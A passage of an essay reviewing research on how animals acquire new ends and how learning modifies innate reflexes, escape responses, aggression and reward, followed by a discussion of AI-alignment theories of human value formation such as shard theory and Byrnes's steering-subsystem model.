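In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) think an animal's goals shape both how it represents the world and what it finds rewarding. They reject the assumption that the animal represents the world first and then attaches rewards to it. Someone who only wants to reach the park can treat every route there as the same, but someone who also wants coffee has to distinguish the routes that pass a café. This may be a better description of how goals work, but it doesn't explain where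 the goals come from.

### New ends or only new means

A person may start out wanting money for food and later want money for its own sake. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) distinguishes **innate incentives**, such as food and pain, which matter to an animal because of its evolutionary history, from **acquired incentives**, which start out neutral and become ends in themselves through learning. Someone who values money only as a means should lose interest in it once it can't buy anything they want.

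The main evidence for acquired incentives comes from conditioned reinforcement, in which a signal for a reward becomes rewarding itself. This is why rats will press a lever that only turns on a light they associate with food.

Learning seems to create punishments in a similar way. Rats avoid pressing a lever that produces a signal for shock, and they prefer options that produce a signal that no shock is coming. In one experiment, pigeons chose between two options that both produced a signal for food, and they avoided the one that also produced a signal for no food. Rigoli suggests one principle could explain all these cases. A signal may gain value if it means things are about to go better than expected, and lose value if it means they will go worse.

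But a rat that presses for a light might still be doing so because it expects food. Parkinson and colleagues tested this in 2005. They first taught rats that a visual cue signalled sugar solution, then devalued the sugar by pairing it with illness. After that, they introduced a lever that produced the cue, and the rats still worked for it. Rigoli concludes that the cue had become valuable in itself, and thinks its stored value had become part of the reward function the rats used to make decisions.

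That conclusion depends on the rats having learned to find the sugar disgusting. Balleine and Dickinson found that rats may have to taste a food again after an illness before they stop working for it. Rigoli doesn't report how often Parkinson's rats had the sugar and the drug together, or whether they tasted the sugar again afterwards. If they didn't taste it again, they may have worked for the cue because they still expected to enjoy the sugar.

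### Could it be a habit?

Suppose the rats had learned to dislike the sugar. They could have formed a new habit, but they could not have been repeating an old one, because they had never used the lever when they liked the sugar.

The actor–critic model shows how this can happen. In the model, a cue with a stored value can strengthen an action that produces it. Making the sugar disgusting in the cue's absence doesn't change the cue's value, so the cue can still strengthen pressing. The rat presses more without expecting or wanting the cue. The cue trains the action the way food trained Thorndike's cats.

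This account also explains why rats eventually stop working for a cue that never leads to food. Each time the cue appears without food, its stored value falls, so it becomes less able to keep the rats pressing. This decline is less expected if the rats want the cue for its own sake, although an acquired value could also fade. Rigoli suggests that the cue's value might survive and return in a different setting, as some conditioned responses do, but nobody has tested this for conditioned reinforcement.

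Rigoli considers the objection that stored values, by definition, can't belong to a reward function, and replies that this definition would rule out learned rewards before anyone had looked for them. The reply seems fair, but it doesn't show that the rats were pressing in order to get the cue, which is what would make the cue an end. The finding that rats sometimes become less sensitive to devaluation after longer training doesn't show this either, because researchers have yet to test whether the same is true of conditioned reinforcement.

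Two other findings leave the same gap. In an experiment by Rescorla, rats learned that a light signalled food, and then that a tone signalled the light. After the food had lost its value, the rats no longer responded to the light but still responded to the tone, so their response to the tone didn't depend on the food's current value. But this was a conditioned response, and nobody has shown that rats would work for such a tone after devaluation. In 2008, Burke and colleagues found that rats need the orbitofrontal cortex to work for a cue because of the particular food it signals, but not to work for a cue's more general value. This supports the idea that cues can reinforce actions in two ways, but it doesn't settle whether the second involves wanting the cue or only strengthening a habit.

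A better experiment would devalue the cue itself. Rats could learn to press one lever for a light and another for a sound, after both cues had signalled a food that the rats no longer liked. The experimenter would then pair the light with a mild shock, away from the levers, and test the rats with neither cue available. If they immediately pressed the light lever less than the other, they must have been pressing it at least partly to get the light. If they pressed both levers equally, habit would be the simpler explanation, provided they had learned to dislike the light.

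Acquiring new ends plausibly helps an animal because valuing something that usually leads to food or safety can save it a lot of planning. Rigoli compares this to breaking a long task into smaller ones. However, the animal may keep pursuing the thing after it has stopped being useful. *The psychology of ultimate values* (Rigoli, 2021) extends the idea to abstract aims such as conquest or the pursuit of knowledge.

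### Taking over other people's incentives

People might also acquire ends by watching what others pursue, which Rigoli calls **imitative incentive learning**. A child who starts to want tins because other children collect them would have acquired a new end. A child who sees another child open a tin and eat a biscuit has instead learned a new means of getting something they already want.

Most studies of imitation can't show whether people gained a new preference or acted on one they already had. In one study, people chose between pictures that could earn them money, and were more likely to choose a picture after seeing someone else choose it. They may have come to value the picture, or they may have thought the other person knew which one paid. In another study, reading about someone who was trying to earn money made people work harder for money, but only if they already cared about money,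 so the reading seems to have activated an existing goal.

Rigoli's strongest evidence comes from an experiment that Greer and Singer-Dudek published in 2008. Children aged three to five received a plastic disc for each correct response on a task, but the discs did not improve their performance. They then watched other children receive discs but could not see what those children were doing to earn them. When they worked for discs again, they performed better. The discs had never come with food, toys or anything else the children already valued, so Rigoli concludes that the children had come to want the discs for their own sake.

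The experiment makes ordinary conditioned reinforcement unlikely, but a child who sees others being given discs might reasonably suppose that they can be exchanged for something, such as a toy, or that they show the adult is pleased. The discs would then be a means to something the child already wanted. The same question about habit also arises, because a disc that had become rewarding could strengthen correct responses without the child aiming to get one. A stronger test would offer children a choice between two tasks, only one of which earned discs, after they had learned that the discs couldn't be exchanged for anything and that the adult didn't care which task they chose.

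## Learning that changes reflexes and instincts themselves, 1983 to the present

Even if an animal can learn to value something new, the responses and values it started with may stay as they were. The dog that Pavlov's group trained to accept an electric current, for example, may have kept its defensive reflex. Learning could affect an innate response in at least four ways:

- **Changed strength.** The same stimulus triggers the same response, but the pathway between them has changed, so the response is larger or smaller.
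- **Learned inhibition.** The pathway still works, but something the animal has learned holds it in check.
- **Changed trigger.** The response is the same, but different stimuli set it off.
- **Changed reward value.** An outcome that the animal innately finds good or bad becomes more or less so.

Researchers often can't tell these apart by behaviour alone, so they switch off parts of the nervous system and see whether the old response comes back, and how quickly.

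### Feeding rats for the size of a reflex

A doctor's tap just below your kneecap stretches a thigh muscle. Sensory fibres carry a signal to the spinal cord, where they connect directly to motoneurons, the nerve cells that make the same muscle contract. This reflex doesn't need the brain, and for most of the past two centuries physiologists thought its pathway was fixed.

Around 1930, Anna Di Giorgio found that damage to an animal's brain could make it send abnormal signals to the spinal cord, and that the cord stayed changed after the signals stopped. The American neuroscientist Jonathan Wolpaw wondered whether a reflex pathway could itself change if reward led the brain to send it the same signal for weeks.

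In Wolpaw's first experiments, published in 1983, a monkey held its elbow at a set angle against a steady force. A brief extra push then stretched its biceps and triggered the reflex. Some monkeys earned a reward when the reflex was larger than a set size, and others when it was smaller. Over days and weeks, the reflex changed in the rewarded direction in 10 of 11 monkeys (Thompson and Wolpaw, 2014, *Operant conditioning of spinal reflexes*).

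Most later work used rats and an electrical counterpart of the stretch reflex, the **H-reflex**. A weak pulse to a leg nerve triggers it without stretching the muscle, so a change in the muscle's stretch sensors can't explain the results. The rat moves freely around its cage. Whenever activity in its soleus, a calf muscle, stays within a set range for about two and a half seconds, the equipment delivers a pulse and measures the reflex.

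For ten days the experimenters only measure the reflex. For the next fifty, some rats get a food pellet each time the reflex is above a set size, and others get one each time it is below. A rat goes through 2,000 to 6,000 trials a day and earns 500 to 1,000 pellets. In 75 to 80 per cent of rats, the reflex changes by at least 20 per cent in the rewarded direction. It ends at about 175 per cent of its starting size in rats rewarded for larger reflexes and 55 per cent in those rewarded for smaller ones. The muscle's activity before the pulse doesn't change, so the rats are not simply tensing or relaxing the leg.

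The method works about as often in people as in animals, though people see a green or red bar on a screen instead of getting food. They do only 3 to 5 per cent as many trials, yet their reflexes grow to about 140 per cent of their starting size or shrink to about 69 per cent.

This is instrumental conditioning, because the food depends on the size of the reflex. But reward could produce the change without the rat knowing that its reflex earns food. *The negotiated equilibrium model of spinal cord function* (Wolpaw, 2018) suggests that the cerebellum receives a copy of the signals going to the spinal cord, along with a signal that food has come. When the two coincide, the cerebellum changes so that the same outgoing signals become more likely. This resembles Thorndike's law of effect, except that reward strengthens a signal inside the nervous system instead of a visible movement.

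### Where the change lies

Part of the change is in the spinal cord. After training that shrinks the reflex, the motoneurons need more stimulation to fire and have more connections from cells that inhibit them. In monkeys with a smaller reflex in one leg, the difference between the legs lasted at least several days after surgeons cut the cord off from the brain.

The brain also has to change. Wolpaw describes experiments in which researchers damaged one part of a rat's nervous system after its reflex had shrunk, and kept training the rat.

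| Part damaged | What happened to the decrease |
|---|---|
| Corticospinal tract, the main pathway from the cortex to the spinal cord | Disappeared over 5 to 10 days |
| Nuclei that carry the cerebellum's output | Some disappeared at once, and the rest after about 40 days |
| Inferior olive, which sends signals to the cerebellum | Some disappeared over 10 days, and the rest after about 40 days |

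Damaging any of these before training prevented the reflex from shrinking. Wolpaw concludes that the cerebellum maintains a change in the cortex, which maintains the change in the spinal cord.

The slow fading after the first kind of damage shows that learning changed the strength of the reflex pathway, although the new strength needed support from the brain. If the cortex had simply been holding the reflex down, the reflex should have recovered as soon as the tract was cut. The change also gradually reverses if the experimenters start rewarding the opposite size.

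This account leaves some results unexplained. After all three kinds of damage, the reflex ended up larger than it had been before training. In the monkeys with severed cords, the reflexes in both legs were larger than in untrained monkeys, even though training had shrunk one of them. Rats also don't seem to need the corticospinal tract to maintain a larger reflex, so larger reflexes may work differently from smaller ones.

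### Why the rats don't limp

Walking uses the same motoneurons as the reflex, and changing the reflex also changes how a rat walks. After a rat is trained to have a larger soleus reflex, its ankle is at a wider angle when it walks, but its hips stay level and its steps even, possibly because the angle of the hip changes to compensate. The reflex of a thigh muscle usually changes in the opposite direction to the soleus reflex.

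Wolpaw explains this with the idea of a **negotiated equilibrium**. Each behaviour has a few features that matter, such as even steps in walking. When one starts to go wrong, feedback to the brain leads to changes that correct it. Many behaviours share the same spinal cells, so correcting one can disturb another, and the corrections continue until the cord reaches a state in which all the behaviours work well enough. "Negotiation" is a metaphor for this repeated adjustment. Professional ballet dancers may be an example. They have unusually small H-reflexes, probably because of their training, and a distinctive walk.

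The theory predicts that changing the reflex will spoil walking if the brain gets no feedback. Researchers tested this in rats by cutting the pathways that carry information about the position and movement of the hind legs to the brain. The cut alone did not make the rats limp, but when reflex training followed, they limped and their hips tilted.

This shows that the compensation depends on feedback, but the balance could come from many separate corrections or from a single system coordinating all the behaviours, since both would need that feedback. In *Heksor*, Wolpaw and Kamesar (2022) prefer separate corrections as the simpler hypothesis and find no evidence for a central coordinator, but they accept that the mechanism is still unknown. They compare the problem to one in artificial neural networks, where learning a second task can destroy the ability to do the first.

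Compensation does not always cancel the effects of training. Some rats limped because a spinal injury had weakened one leg. Training that enlarged the soleus reflex in that leg made their steps even again, and their walking kept improving after training ended. In people with partial spinal injuries and overactive reflexes, training for a smaller reflex made walking faster and more even. Learning that changes a reflex can therefore also change a movement that nobody rewarded.

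### Mice that stop running from a shadow

A dark disc that expands overhead looks to a mouse like a bird diving at it, and the mouse usually runs for shelter or freezes. Running for shelter is more complex than a stretch reflex, since the mouse has to know where the shelter is. The signal to escape comes from two midbrain regions, the superior colliculus and the periaqueductal grey, and doesn't require the cortex.

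In *Threat history controls flexible escape behavior in mice* (2022), Lenzi, Cossell and colleagues found that mice that had lived alone for two to seven days escaped from a dark expanding disc on 125 of 132 trials. They kept other mice behind a partition and showed them 24 expanding discs, one every 40 seconds, which were faint at first and gradually became darker, with nothing bad following. When the experimenters then removed the partition and showed the dark disc, these mice failed to escape on 171 of 177 trials. They did not freeze either.

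Fifteen minutes of training suppressed a response that could save a mouse's life, and the effect lasted. Each mouse was tested at only one interval after training, and the four tested after two weeks ignored the disc on all 12 trials.

The mice had not become fearless or learned that the place was safe. Trained mice still ran on 11 of 12 trials when they heard a burst of noise in the same part of the box, and they still retreated from a live cricket, both about as often as untrained mice did.

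They had not simply got used to seeing the disc either. Shortly before the training, some mice saw three dark discs and ran from all of them. By the end, these mice had seen more discs than those that went straight into training, yet they still escaped on 13 of 18 trials, compared with 1 of 30 for the others. This may be partly because an animal that has just run away has had no chance to find out that staying was safe.

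### A brake on the instinct

Mederos, Blakely and colleagues (2025), in *Overwriting an instinct*, used a similar training method to look for the brain changes behind this learning. They first switched off parts of the visual cortex with light, which did not affect escape in untrained mice. When they did this during training, the mice failed to learn and kept running from the disc. When they did it after training, the mice still ignored the disc, so they needed these areas to learn to suppress escape but not to keep suppressing it.

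The lasting change was in the ventrolateral geniculate nucleus, or vLGN, a small region deep in the brain. Most of its cells inhibit other cells, including those in the superior colliculus that help start an escape. Mederos and colleagues propose the following sequence:

1. In an untrained mouse, other inhibitory cells hold back the vLGN cells that receive signals from the visual cortex. The disc therefore excites these vLGN cells only weakly, and the mouse runs.
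2. During training, signals from the visual cortex reach these cells while the mouse sees the disc. The cells release endocannabinoids, chemicals that reduce the inhibition acting on them.
3. After training, this inhibition stays low. The disc now excites the vLGN cells strongly, and they inhibit the superior colliculus, so the mouse stays where it is.

Several experiments support this. When Mederos and colleagues blocked the production of endocannabinoids in the vLGN, the mice did not learn. A drug that acts on the same receptors as endocannabinoids stopped untrained mice from escaping for a long time. Activating the relevant vLGN cells with light also suppressed escape in mice that had never seen the disc.

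The most important result for this question is that trained mice ran from the disc again when the experimenters silenced the vLGN. When the silencing stopped, the mice immediately went back to ignoring the disc.

Training therefore seems to have strengthened the inhibition of an instinct that still worked, which makes "overwriting" a misleading word. If training had erased the escape response, silencing another region should not have brought it back, and the mice had no opportunity to relearn it. The H-reflex, by contrast, took days to recover after surgeons cut its connection to the cortex.

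Mederos and colleagues acknowledge that silencing the vLGN might make any mouse quicker to escape, trained or not. That would weaken the claim that the silencing removed exactly what the mice had learned, but not the conclusion that they could still escape. It is harder to decide what counts as part of the instinct. The vLGN receives signals directly from the eye and can affect escape in untrained mice, so one could reasonably say that the brake is part of the innate system and that learning changed the system there.

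### Bringing the fear back with a shock

Conway, Autore and colleagues (2025), in *Extinction and subsequent updating of innate fear responses*, repeatedly showed expanding discs to mice for six days, until the mice no longer froze or went to the shelter in response. The mice still didn't respond at least three weeks later, or when tested in a different box. Learned fears usually return after a delay like this or in a different box, even after similar training.

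The experimenters then gave some of these mice a single foot shock at the end of a series of discs. The next day, the discs made them freeze again. A shock without the discs did not have this effect, so the mice had not simply become more nervous.

This looks like the old instinct returning, but two findings suggest otherwise. The mice froze without going to the shelter, so only part of the original response came back. The deep superior colliculus and the periaqueductal grey had responded strongly to the disc on the first day and only weakly after the six days of exposure. Their responses stayed weak when the freezing returned. (Another measure of overall activity in these regions did recover, but many of the cells that had originally responded to the disc remained less active.)

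After the shock, the mice needed a different brain region, the ventral hippocampus, to freeze at the disc. Conway and colleagues labelled cells there that were active when a mouse first saw the disc. Silencing these cells did not affect the original fear, but after the shock it stopped the mice from freezing. When the experimenters showed the disc again 90 seconds later without silencing the cells, the mice froze.

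The restored freezing was therefore at least partly a learned fear. The original instinct may still have contributed, because the same procedure failed with a disc that the mice had never feared. This disc darkened without expanding, and although the mice noticed it, they did not freeze at it the day after it was paired with a shock. Conway and colleagues conclude that a memory of the first fear made the new one easier to learn.

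These results are compatible with those from the vLGN. Stronger inhibition from the vLGN would make the superior colliculus respond less, and the mice could still learn a new reason to freeze. But Conway and colleagues did not silence the vLGN, so the change in their mice may instead have occurred in the midbrain itself.

Learning can also change one part of a defensive response and leave another alone. In *Interpeduncular GABAergic neuron function controls threat processing and innate defensive adaptive learning* (2025), Williams, Snively and colleagues showed mice four to seven series of discs a day for three days. The mice froze less and spent less time hiding, but they reached the nest as quickly as before and their top speed was about the same. The interpeduncular nucleus, another midbrain region, responded less each day.

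### What an innate response needs before it appears

Escape from a looming disc also depends on experience as a mouse grows up. Narushima, Agetsuma and Nabekura (2022), in *Development and experience-dependent modulation of the defensive behaviors of mice*, tested mice that had never seen such a disc. Three-week-olds escaped on 18 per cent of trials and four-week-olds on 66 per cent.

Other mice spent that week in a box, either in complete darkness or with normal lighting. Those from the dark box escaped on 22 per cent of trials and the others on 54 per cent, and those from the dark box also froze more often. A separate group of mice from the dark box spent a further week in normal light and still escaped on only 23 per cent of trials. But mice that had been tested with the disc straight after leaving the dark box escaped on 40 per cent of trials a week later.

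In Narushima and colleagues' experiments, mice raised in normal light often ran the first time they saw the looming disc. Their conclusion that a mouse needs to see a visual threat to develop the escape response is therefore too strong. Ordinary visual experience is apparently enough if it comes at the right age, and seeing a looming disc may partly make up for missing that experience.

Even pulling a limb away from something painful depends on early experience. Wolpaw and Kamesar describe rats whose spinal cords were cut just after birth. As adults, these rats often moved a limb towards a painful stimulus. Input from the brain normally helps shape this reflex early in life, as Lehrman would have expected. Both responses can still count as innate in the sense used here, since nobody has to train or reward them.

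### Winning fights

The looming experiments mostly show learning suppressing an instinct, but experience can also strengthen one, as it does with aggression in male mice. A male can attack an intruder without any training, but NYU Langone's *Findings May Shed Light on Waning Effectiveness of Antipsychotic Drugs* reports that the more fights a mouse won, the more fights it later started.

Part of the change is in the ventromedial hypothalamus, which helps produce attacks. *Familiarity Gates Socially Transmitted Aggression via the Medial Amygdala* describes earlier work in which a recent fight made mice more aggressive by strengthening connections to this region from the medial amygdala, which processes social signals. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, reports that longer winning streaks also change how easily nerve cells fire and the shape of the tiny spines where they receive signals.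 Caltech's *How Aggression Leads to More Aggression* notes that the effects of fighting experience probably depend on several parts of the brain.

The clearest evidence that stronger connections cause more aggression comes from a study of stress, *Traumatic Stress Induces Prolonged Aggression Increase through Synaptic Potentiation*. Foot shocks made mice more aggressive for at least a week and strengthened connections from the medial amygdala to the ventromedial hypothalamus and one other region. Weakening these connections straight after the shocks suppressed the rise in aggression without affecting anxiety-like behaviour. This is good evidence that changes in connection strength affect aggression, but the mice had not learned that attacking worked. Watching familiar mice fight can also make a mouse more aggressive, although researchers haven't established whether this strengthens the same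 connections.

Dopamine seems to matter most while aggression is developing. Polan's *Dopamine Drives Aggression Learning in Males* summarises experiments in which preventing one brain region from making dopamine kept inexperienced mice from becoming aggressive but did not stop experienced fighters from fighting. We would expect this if dopamine helps to train the response, which then no longer depends on it. But changing the activity of dopamine cells also raised or lowered aggression in inexperienced mice, so dopamine may affect how much they want to fight as well as what they learn from fighting.

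### New triggers

Classical conditioning can give an innate response a new trigger. It is less clear whether experience can make the original trigger unnecessary. In male rodents, the smell of a female is normally critical for starting sexual behaviour. *Flexibility of neural circuits regulating mating behaviors in mice and flies* reports that damage to the sense of smell severely disrupts mating in many species, but less so in sexually experienced males. These males may have learned to respond to other cues, or experience may have made them readier to mate, so that a weaker smell is enough.

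Experience also changes which events activate the ventromedial hypothalamus. According to *Ventromedial Hypothalamus and the Generation of Aggression*, in a male mouse without sexual experience, many of the same cells respond to both males and females. After brief experience with females, the responses to the two sexes become much more distinct, but only in animals that have started to mount and fight. This could help the mouse direct each behaviour at the right target.

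In another experiment, mice learned to poke their noses into a hole for the chance to attack another mouse. Cells in the same region, which helps to produce innate attacks, responded little to poking at first but became active before, during and after each poke once the mice had learned the task. The recordings don't show whether this activity caused the learned poking or only accompanied it.

### Does the reward itself change?

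The evidence that learning changes innate reward values is the weakest. Rats that have been ill after drinking sugar solution can come to find it disgusting, but the aversion is to that particular food. They might enjoy another sweet food as much as ever, so their innate liking for sweetness may not have changed. Incentive learning doesn't show such a change either, because a rat that discovers the value of sugar when hungry may be learning about a value that sugar already had for it in that state.

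Fighting may be a better example. *Aggression Results in the Phosphorylation of ERK1/2 in the Nucleus Accumbens* reports that female Syrian hamsters spend more time in places where they have fought and seek out other hamsters to fight. Hamsters that have fought before also attack sooner. The paper describes a cycle in which rewarding fights increase the motivation to fight again.

The time hamsters spend in those places suggests that fighting is rewarding, but not that each fight makes the next one more rewarding. A hamster might fight more because it has learned where to find opponents, or because it has discovered how rewarding fighting already was. Attacking sooner doesn't settle the question either, since stronger connections to the hypothalamus, like those in mice, could speed up an attack without making it more rewarding.

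## Alignment theorists on how innate rewards become human values, from 2011

The link between innate responses and values also interests researchers in AI alignment, who try to build AI systems that pursue what people intend. A programmer can give a machine a simple reward signal, but nobody knows how to write a definition of kindness into it. Similarly, human genes can't specify a particular friend or a system of justice, yet many people come to care about such things. The alignment researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner argue that human development is the only known process that reliably produces agents who care about things in the real world and, at least sometimes, about each other. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, proposes studying how human social instincts work as one route to safe AI.

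Most of this work consists of essays on LessWrong and similar forums. The essays draw on neuroscience but include almost no original experiments.

### A robot with a reflex and no goal

In *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011), the American psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander imagines a robot that moves forward, sweeps its camera around and fires a laser at anything that looks blue enough. Anyone watching would conclude that it wants to get rid of blue objects.

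Alexander then adds a grey projector that casts a blue hologram. The robot fires at the hologram repeatedly, without effect, and ignores the projector. When someone covers its camera with a lens that makes yellow things look blue, the robot doesn't resist, and afterwards it shoots yellow things. Alexander calls the robot a "behavior-executor". It fails the same kind of test as Hershberger's chicks, which kept chasing food that moved away from them.

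Knowledge can turn a reflex into a goal-directed action only if it affects what the agent does. Alexander gives the robot a separate module with a human-level mind, which understands holograms but has no influence on the shooting, so the robot carries on as before. If this mind had learned about itself only by watching the robot, it might believe its purpose was to destroy blue things, and be horrified when the robot started shooting yellow ones.

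The commenter Wei Dai pointed out another problem, which remains even if the robot can plan. Suppose it models the world as a flat grid of coloured squares and prefers grids with less blue. The real world isn't such a grid, so it is unclear what the robot wants to happen in it. Another commenter replied that people, unlike the robot, can reflect on what they want when their picture of the world changes.

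### A baby learns to want juice

Pope and Turner's answer is **shard theory**. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner worked, gives the example of a friend's smile. Seeing the smile activates a person's reward system, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to see the friend or tell a joke. The person is then more likely to have those thoughts in similar situations. Pope and Turner call a set of tendencies with a shared history of reward a **shard**.

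Their main example is a baby who learns to want juice. They assume that her genes supply a circuit that produces reward when she tastes sugar while hungry, and that most of the detailed wiring of her cortex starts out random. She then learns in stages:

1. **A simple habit.** The baby happens to pick up a pouch of juice and sip from it. Reward strengthens whatever her brain did just beforehand, so she becomes more likely to reach for a pouch in front of her.
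2. **A model of the room.** Her brain constantly predicts what she will sense next and corrects its mistakes, which requires no reward. Eventually she can represent juice that is behind her.
3. **A longer sequence.** With juice behind her, she happens to turn round. Seeing it triggers the old habit, and she drinks. Reward now also strengthens turning round when she thinks there is juice behind her.
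4. **Planning.** She can already predict the results of her movements, and reward strengthens the use of those predictions to get juice. She has other shards by now, and each makes some plans more likely and others less so. Pope and Turner compare this to bidding.

The first stage is Thorndike's law of effect. Pope and Turner add that reward can strengthen a thought as well as a movement. The thought that led the baby to drink was about juice, not her reward system, so she comes to want juice rather than activity in that system. If she later learned that a wire in her brain could produce the same reward, her juice shard would still weigh against getting the wire, because she would then drink less juice.

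The theory offers explanations for some inconsistencies in how people behave. Many people would ruin their shoes to save a child drowning in front of them but would not give the price of the shoes to save a distant child. If most of the reward for helping children comes from seeing them smile, the tendency to help should be strongest face to face. Someone might also avoid the sweets aisle in a supermarket because seeing sweets would activate a tendency that would upset their plans.

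Such explanations are easy to produce when nobody has measured a person's history of rewards. Pope and Turner reply that the theory can't explain just anything, since it gives no reason, for example, to expect people to become timid near tall sunflowers. But they made up that example knowing that people don't behave this way, so it is a weak test. They also acknowledge a pigeon experiment that seems to contradict their explanation of the sunk cost fallacy, the tendency to persist with something because one has already invested in it.

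A larger problem is that shard theorists define a value as any context-dependent influence on decisions, which groups conditioned responses, habits and goal-directed actions together. They also suggest that a person's current hunger strongly controls which food shards are active. That fits the salt-deprived rats but not Balleine's well-fed rats, which kept working for food until they had eaten it while full.

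### Does the theory fit human deliberation?

Critics argue that shard theory describes simple learning machines better than people. A person can adopt an explicit goal, keep it in mind and direct their attention to it, even when something else is more tempting. The critics think this requires more than a collection of learned tendencies.

Pope and Turner allow for shards that plan and reflect, not only simple habits. The disagreement is about whether reward can build deliberation out of simpler tendencies or whether the brain needs a distinct system for it. The brain-damage experiments on rats support some separation between habits and goal-directed action, but they don't show how the goal-directed system develops. Pope and Turner also accept that they have not explained how people acquire values by imitation, or revise them through moral philosophy without external reward.

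Another criticism is that someone who can reflect might work out what makes experiences rewarding and start to pursue that directly. Pope and Turner agree that people can come to value rewarding experiences for their own sake, but think even committed hedonists also care about other things.

### Can genes refer to a learned concept?

Shard theory relies on Turner's argument in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) that genes can't directly build in many human values and biases. It is hard to find the part of a trained neural network that represents trees. The concept of death is similarly hard to locate in the brain, because each person learns it and it probably forms at no predictable place. Turner infers that genes can't specify a circuit that detects thoughts of death and makes the person afraid.

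This is a good argument against a direct, prewired connection between a learned concept and an innate reaction. But some innate reactions don't need a learned concept. A mouse can run from an expanding dark disc without using its cortex, so it needs no concept of a bird. Genes can also make a value more likely by affecting how an animal learns.

*The heritability of human values*, a critique of shard theory, objects that genetic differences account for part of the variation in people's values. Defenders reply that mathematical ability is also heritable, though evolution presumably did not build in algebra. Genes might affect how fast parts of the brain learn, or how they are first connected. Heritability therefore shows neither that a value is innate nor that the innate part is simple. One respondent to the critique guesses that describing a person's innate reward circuitry would take thousands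 of lines of code, compared with millions or billions for everything an adult likes and wants.

The chicks that expected hidden objects to stay put, despite seeing thousands of examples to the contrary, are harder to explain if animals learn all their concepts from scratch. If that expectation is innate, genes might be able to connect a reaction to it. But the finding may not apply to humans, and the expectation may depend on circuits outside the parts of the brain that do most of the learning.

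### How a thought could trigger an innate reaction

Byrnes agrees that genes can't contain the location of a learned concept, and proposes that the brain manages without this information by using two subsystems. The **learning subsystem** includes the cortex, striatum, hippocampus, amygdala and cerebellum, and makes up more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume. Its outputs are of little use at first. The **steering subsystem**, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate drives and reactions, and sends reward and other training signals to the learning subsystem. A squirrel and a child may learn in much the same way, but the squirrel's steering subsystem rewards burying nuts, while the child's rewards gaining other people's approval.

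As Byrnes explains in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), everything a person knows about the world takes the form of unlabelled patterns of activity in the learning subsystem. Some of these patterns, such as the one for an insult, must somehow set off the right innate reaction. He illustrates his solution with a simpler case, the fear of spiders:

1. **Detection.** A spider runs across the floor. The steering subsystem has its own crude visual system, which responds to the movement and makes the person's heart race. It might respond to a centipede too, and miss a spider that keeps still.
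2. **Attention.** A reflex turns the person's eyes and attention to the spider. If they were daydreaming about Taylor Swift, the daydream stops, and the patterns that represent the spider become active in the cortex.
3. **Prediction.** A small group of cells, perhaps in the amygdala, receives signals from many of these patterns and learns which ones predict the reaction. It learns from prediction errors, much as in the Rescorla–Wagner rule.
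4. **Generalisation.** Later, someone says that there is a spider behind the person. They can't see it, but the words activate the same patterns. The predictor responds, and this sets off the reaction.

The thought of a spider is now a conditioned stimulus. Without the shift of attention in the second step, the person might have come to fear Taylor Swift instead. The genes only had to specify which reaction the predictor should learn to predict, not where the concept of a spider would form.

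Byrnes suggests that people have hundreds or thousands of these predictors, for reactions such as crying, getting goosebumps and tasting something sweet. The predictors let the steering subsystem respond to a plan before the person carries it out. When someone thinks of going down to the cellar, the steering subsystem combines the predictors' responses to that thought with information about the body, then sends back a signal that either strengthens the thought or makes the person drop it.

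This could explain the behavior of the salt-deprived rats, since the lever would have made them expect salt, and their need for it would have overridden the value they had learned. But by the same reasoning, Balleine's well-fed rats should have lost interest in the food at once, so the account must also explain why they didn't.

Good evidence supports the existence of innate visual detectors in the midbrain and the amygdala's role in classical conditioning. It is much less certain that a predictor can attach an innate reaction to any abstract thought, or that people have hundreds of such predictors. Byrnes is more confident about the detectors and predictors than about the role of attention.

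### Matching a crude detector to a learned concept

Jacob Cannell made a similar suggestion, which he calls **correlation-guided proxy matching**. One of his examples is imprinting. A duckling hatches with a simple detector for its mother and forms a more accurate representation of her as it learns to see. The brain finds this learned representation by its correlation with the simple detector, and the learned representation then takes over from the detector.

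Suppose the simple detector is active at 100 of 1,000 moments. The learned pattern for the mother is active at 90 of those 100 and at only 20 of the other 900. The pattern for reeds is active at 50 of the 100 and 450 of the 900, so it is equally common whether or not the detector is active. The mother pattern matches the detector better, so the brain connects it to following. The duckling might then recognise its mother even when she is too still or too far away to activate the simple detector.

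Cannell's and Byrnes's mechanisms both avoid Turner's problem, because the innate cue only has to be right often enough to pick out the correct concept in normal surroundings. Both mechanisms can also pick out the wrong concept, as happened with the goslings that followed Lorenz, which had attached their innate response to a man.

An essay in the magazine Asterisk describes a 2012 computer model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman in which simple cues train more abstract concepts. They proposed that infants start with a cue for one thing making another move. The model labels the likely mover a "hand". It also has an innate face detector, and it uses the assumption that people tend to look at hands to learn to tell where someone is looking. The model supports the idea that crude cues can teach useful concepts, but it doesn't show that infants learn this way, or how a concept comes to matter to them.

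### From spiders to friends

To care about a friend, a person needs to react to how the friend feels. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes suggests that people have innate detectors for faces, voices and other signs of a person. Predictors learn from these detectors, so that thinking about someone absent can affect a person much as their presence would.

Suppose you notice that your colleague Zoe looks tense. Byrnes proposes that noticing a person briefly draws attention away from your own bodily sensations. Your other thoughts are about Zoe, so the part of your cortex that represents feelings settles on one that fits them, which is stress. This activates a predictor that learned from your own stress. Because the person detectors are active at the same moment, the steering subsystem can treat the predictor's response as a sign of Zoe's stress.

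The resulting reward depends on your relationship with her. Byrnes's proposal amounts roughly to:

reward = friendliness × importance × the other person's apparent pleasure

Suppose, using invented numbers, friendliness is 0.5 for a friend and −0.5 for an enemy, and importance is 1 for both. If each seems to be suffering, with a pleasure of −0.8, the friend's suffering produces a reward of −0.4 in the observer and the enemy's produces +0.4. The same circuit could therefore produce both compassion and spite.

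It could also make people want their friends to like them. People react strongly when someone turns to look at them, and at that moment the other person is usually thinking about them. The reward would then often come from someone being pleased with them in particular. Byrnes thinks the desire to be liked is central to why people seek status and follow norms.

This is the most speculative part of his theory, as he acknowledges, and he can only guess where in the brain these signals might be. He cites an experiment in which rats freed trapped companions, but only ones they were friendly towards. The result would fit a circuit for compassion, but as he points out, rats might simply find another rat's happy squeak rewarding.

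### Is this the "lizard brain" again?

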